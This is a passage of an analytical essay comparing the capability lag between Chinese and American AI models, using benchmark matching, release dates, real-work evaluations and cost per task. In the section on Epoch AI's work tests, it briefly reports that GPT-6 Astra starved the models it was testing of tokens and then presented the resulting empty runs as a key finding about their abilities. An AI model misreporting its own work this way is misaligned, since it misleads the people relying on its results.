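The matching rule has its largest effect on the ECI. If models within one point of each other count as equal, the first American model clearly ahead of V4 Pro is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag falls from 8.6 months to 5.2. It falls to 5.0 if someone looks for a similar model and picks Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.6. The two models do have similar scores, but Opus 4.5 was not the first American model to reach that level. Converting points to months gives a longer lag. V4 Pro was 11.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or almost ten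 months at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

Test settings explain much less of the difference in lags. CAISI's check on GPQA suggests that it ran V4 Pro correctly, and AISI's larger budget changed nothing. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are about six points below the official ones. The best American score on that test rose by roughly 15 points a month over the winter, and at that rate six points is less than half a month of progress.

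Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra computing power on each answer, would not change V4 Pro's lag on the ECI either, because the standard version of GPT-5 had already reached V4 Pro's level.

It is harder to judge how much of the difference is due to chance. CAISI puts V4 Pro's ability at 800, plus or minus 28, which is equivalent to half a month of lag in either direction. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 146.9 to 156.9, which would give lags of 12.3 and 1.6 months. That range overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because much of the interval's width comes from shifts of the whole scale, which move all models' scores together.

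### One lag or several

An overall lag is not a simple average of the lags in different fields. Suppose an index gives two tests equal weight, and the leader gains r₁ points a month on one and r₂ on the other. If both sides improve steadily along the same path, the score gap on each test is the leader's pace times the lag. The lag on the index is then:

overall lag = (r₁ × lag₁ + r₂ × lag₂) ÷ (r₁ + r₂)

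Suppose an index gives coding and mathematics equal weight. The follower is two months behind in coding, where the leader gains six points a month, and ten months behind in mathematics, where the leader gains one. The follower therefore trails by 12 points in coding and 10 in mathematics. Dividing the combined gap of 22 points by the leader's combined gain of seven points a month gives an overall lag of 3.1 months, although the average of the two lags is six. Coding counts six times as much as mathematics towards the overall lag because coding scores rise six times as fast. If progress in coding slowed to one point a month, the overall lag would rise to six months even if the follower stayed two months behind in coding and ten in mathematics.

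A single figure is still useful for following a trend. If an evaluator keeps the same tests, weights and rule for several years, a change in the lag is some evidence of who is gaining, even if the level depends on arbitrary choices. Someone judging export controls needs roughly this kind of trend. Epoch AI comes closer to providing it than CAISI does, because Epoch links old and new tests on a public scale and lets anyone recalculate the lag, whereas CAISI's published set of tests changed twice between November 2025 and July 2026.

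For most other purposes, giving a lag for each field seems more honest than giving a single figure such as "eight months". In April 2026, V4 Pro could fairly be described as two or three months behind on competition mathematics and many everyday coding tasks, five months on short hacking tasks, at least seven on long ones, and about eight on two broad indices. A company choosing a coding tool and a hospital protecting its network would then each find the number they need.

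A range also has to be reported with the tests that produced it. If a report says only "two to eight months", one reader could quote two and another eight, and neither would know that the figures differ mostly because the tests set the models different tasks.

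## What a matched score leaves out

On the ECI, Kimi K3 reached a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had first passed 4.4 months earlier. To conclude that Moonshot is 4.4 months behind OpenAI, we have to assume that both companies release models equally soon after finishing them. We also have to assume that models with equal scores are about equally good at real work, and that Moonshot didn't need a much bigger model or budget to get its score. These assumptions can fail even if the test is private, far from its ceiling and free of noise.

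### Finished models and released models

Time-to-match measures the lag between public releases, but a developer has a model before the public does. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, which means OpenAI had finished training it by about August 2022. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7.

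If both delays are known, the correction is simple:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

DeepSeek-V2 was released 14 months after GPT-4 and matched it. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, so the lag between the finished models was about 21 months, minus the time DeepSeek held its own model. If DeepSeek held its model for one month, the lag was about 20 months.

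For Mythos Preview, even the release date is debatable. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that the public got no model of this class until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Suppose that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did reach the level of Mythos Preview when Moonshot unveiled it on October 23, which is likely but unconfirmed. Its lag would then be one of these:

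| Start of the count | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff can use Mythos Preview | February 24 | 7.9 months |
| Anthropic announces it and admits partners | April 7 | 6.5 months |
| The public can use Fable 5 | June 9 | 4.5 months |

The last row makes Moonshot look a little better than it should, because Fable 5 is probably slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. The first row depends on whether the February version was as good as the one Anthropic announced, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes as uncertain. The essay uses the public date, April 7, because nobody outside the companies knows when staff first had most of the other models. That seems right, since using an internal date for one model and public dates for the rest would make the lags inconsistent.

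Which date is best also depends on the question. A defender with early access to Mythos Preview could start preparing in April, while one without it had to wait until June. Someone who wants to know which company is ahead in research needs the internal dates and information about models that are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other work, and had no plans to offer it outside the company. Such a model has no release date, so a lag based on release dates omits it.

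Followers also delay releasing their models. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, it gave selected security partners access in the meantime, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The delays would cancel out if both sides waited equally long, but American developers seem to wait longer at present. The essay's guess is that their more thorough safety testing could make the true lag about a month longer than the measured one.

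### What a pause in releases does to the lag

Leading AI developers have been slowing their releases. In August 2026, OpenAI added safety steps before releasing GPT-6 Astra, after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

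Suppose the pause delays Anthropic's release of a model that scores 180 on the ECI from January to April 2027. If Moonshot releases a model with the same score in September, the measured lag is five months instead of eight. Moonshot has not sped up, and Anthropic's model is as good as it would have been in January. In a comparison of countries, the pause matters only if no other American developer releases a model that scores 180 before April.

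Holding back a model does not always change the lag, though. According to the essay, Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July because American companies were keeping their best models to themselves, and nobody would speak of catching up once Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were out. Both came out by mid-September, and Lee gives their ECI scores as 164 and 166. The score gap between Kimi K3 and the American frontier grew from about five points to almost nine. But Kimi K3's time-to-match lag is still measured from GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so an earlier release of GPT-6 would have changed the headlines but not that lag.

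Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unlike a pause in releases, this should make the next model itself late. But it may set back Anthropic's long-run progress by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026) modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the next release slips by six weeks, a follower that later matches it will seem six weeks closer than it otherwise would have, even though the leader's progress towards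 those capabilities may have slowed by only a few days.

### Equal index scores on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models with similar scores on its index, the ECI, are equally good at the work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared two models that were roughly level at the top of the index, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2.

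*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier round of the study, explains how the tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research projects, are graded. Epoch AI lists what it would check in an employee's work, and the score is the share of those items that the model's work satisfies. Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model at a score of 100%, but at 65% it would reject the work or send it back.

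The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks because such tasks are easier to grade, so two models can have matching scores and still differ in the judgement that open-ended tasks require.

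The 17-point gap matters most to people who plan to correct the model's work. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35% of the items and Fable 5.2 missed 18%, so a reviewer would have about twice as much to fix. For someone who wants to use the work without review, both models fail, and the difference may not matter.

The gap is also a poor guide to how many months one developer is behind another. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so on December 5 OpenAI had been behind its level for about a month at most. A large difference in usefulness can appear between two developers within weeks, and a lag measured in months is too coarse to show it.

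An obvious reply is that the tasks are few and the grading subjective. *The Epoch Brief* put the number of tasks in the October round at 11, all from one research organisation whose own staff decided what good work looks like. Suppose the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task. With 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be:

25 ÷ √11 = 7.5 points

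A 17-point gap would be more than two standard errors, so chance alone probably wouldn't explain it, but the true difference could easily be five points or 30. The October results are another reason for caution. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had ECI scores only two points apart, and each averaged 65%, so the index predicted the October result well even though it predicted the November one badly.

### What users prefer

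The same reply applies to Cloutier and colleagues' preference for Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite. They explain the preference partly by Anthropic's products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and partly by the limits of benchmarks. The first reason has little to do with the model. In late 2025, they found that GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but didn't give users a better experience, because Anthropic had put more work into the software around its model. A follower could match a leader's model and still be months behind on the product built around it.

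In November, the same firm trusted its benchmark over users' impressions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on its GDPx test and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, the reverse of Epoch AI's order. Many people on social media had been criticising Astra, but Kan and colleagues thought the criticism reflected how pleasant the model was to work with rather than how capable it was. The difference in scores is only about six of the 206 tasks and could well be chance. It also depends on how one treats refusals, because both models' safety filters block some of the tasks in hacking, biology and alignment. A blocked task makes a model less useful but doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

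Larger tests of paid work avoid some of these problems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, although Anthropic released them 12 days apart. These are the two models on either side of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, so a difference of less than half a month in lag on that index corresponds to nearly twice the share of projects that a client would accept.

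There is also evidence from Mercor, a data company that extended a public test of office tasks with new ones it keeps private:

| Model | Public test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 ranks last on the public test and first on the extended one. An analyst using the public scores would conclude that Google's small Gemini model had easily matched it. The change in ranking supports the view that Fable 5 is better at real work than some of its benchmark scores suggest, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's taste in products. Two of the models that fell behind Fable 5 on the extended test are Anthropic's own, so the problem isn't limited to developers trying to catch up.

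### The price of a matched score

Developers can raise a score by building a larger model, letting it write more tokens or giving it more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. In practice the gain is smaller because a model often repeats its mistakes, and extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked.

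Leaders' best scores can be expensive. Fable 5.2 has the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, 65, but it used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. A follower that reached 65 at a tenth of the cost would have done more than match Fable 5.2, but its lag would be the same as if it had spent just as much.

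*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes the opposite point, that lags on the ECI are too short. Kimi K3 beats Opus 4.8 on some tests, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the essay infers from a remark by the head of a coding company that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. Kimi K3 also reasons less efficiently than the American models. Its wins are therefore less impressive than they look. Efficiency would matter in an all-out race, because the number and speed of a country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run.

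But open models are often cheaper to use, whatever their size. AISI compared the cost of the open and closed models that it had found similar at hacking:

| Model | One run on a simulated network | Each short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

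On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than the model it matched, and V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. At the advertised prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could give V4 Pro many more attempts than Opus 4.5, but AISI's main comparison gave every model five attempts.

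### Matching at equal cost

To take cost into account, an analyst can set a limit c on spending per task. T(s, c) is then the first date on which a developer had a public model that could reach score s for no more than c, and the lag is:

lag(s, c) = T_follower(s, c) − T_leader(s, c)

An invented example shows how much the limit can matter. Four models can all score 70% on a test, at these costs:

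| Release | Developer | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| January | Leader | $10 |
| May | Follower | $20 |
| August | Follower | $1 |
| October | Leader | $1 |

With no cost limit, the lag is four months, from January to May. With a limit of $10, the follower's May model is too expensive, so the lag grows to seven months. With a limit of $1, the follower reaches the score in August and the leader in October, so the follower is two months ahead.

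For real models, we can roughly estimate the lag at equal price from how fast prices fall. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold each year. At that pace, a price falls by a factor of 2.5 in about 4.3 months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks after 4.3 months, at 2.5 times lower cost. By then, an American developer whose prices followed the trend would have been offering the same ability at about GLM-5.2's price, so the lag at that price would have been close to zero.

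The same calculation gives an implausible answer for V4 Pro, because Opus 4.5 was expensive for its level of ability. A 45-fold fall in price takes almost 18 months, and V4 Pro was only five months behind Opus 4.5, so DeepSeek would be about a year ahead at its own price. CAISI's comparison suggests that it wasn't, because OpenAI already had GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model of similar ability. On the tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

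The range is wide partly because the two companies price new and repeated text differently. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for text that a model has not seen before, but a fifth as much for text sent again from earlier in the same task. If both models use the same number of tokens, reading a 100,000-token document and writing a 2,000-token answer costs 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long agent task with 300,000 new tokens, 9.7 million repeated ones and 200,000 written ones costs $1.36 with V4 Pro and $1.85 with GPT-5.4 mini.

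GPT-5.4 mini was also the only American model that CAISI found neither much worse than V4 Pro on public tests nor much more expensive per token. So DeepSeek was about eight months behind for customers willing to pay for the best American models, but level or slightly ahead for those who wanted to pay DeepSeek's prices.

Open models do less well at equal cost when the tasks are hard. Kan and colleagues looked for the models on GDPx that no other model beat on both score and cost. Nearly all of them came from OpenAI, and the only exception was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the very cheapest end. A low price per attempt is not much use if most attempts fail:

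cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If a leader's model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each solved task costs $20 on average. A follower's model that costs $2 per attempt but succeeds 5% of the time averages $40 per solved task. AISI's cost figures leave out the cost of failed attempts because they cover only tasks that both models always solved.

Equal price is the right basis for comparing what models offer a customer or an attacker. It is a poorer basis for comparing developers' abilities, because a company can charge far more than a model costs to run, or less than it costs. Comparing the computing power each model needs per task would measure those abilities better, but developers of closed models rarely publish the figures. Equal token budgets like CAISI's are only a partial substitute, because larger models generally use more computing power per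 token.
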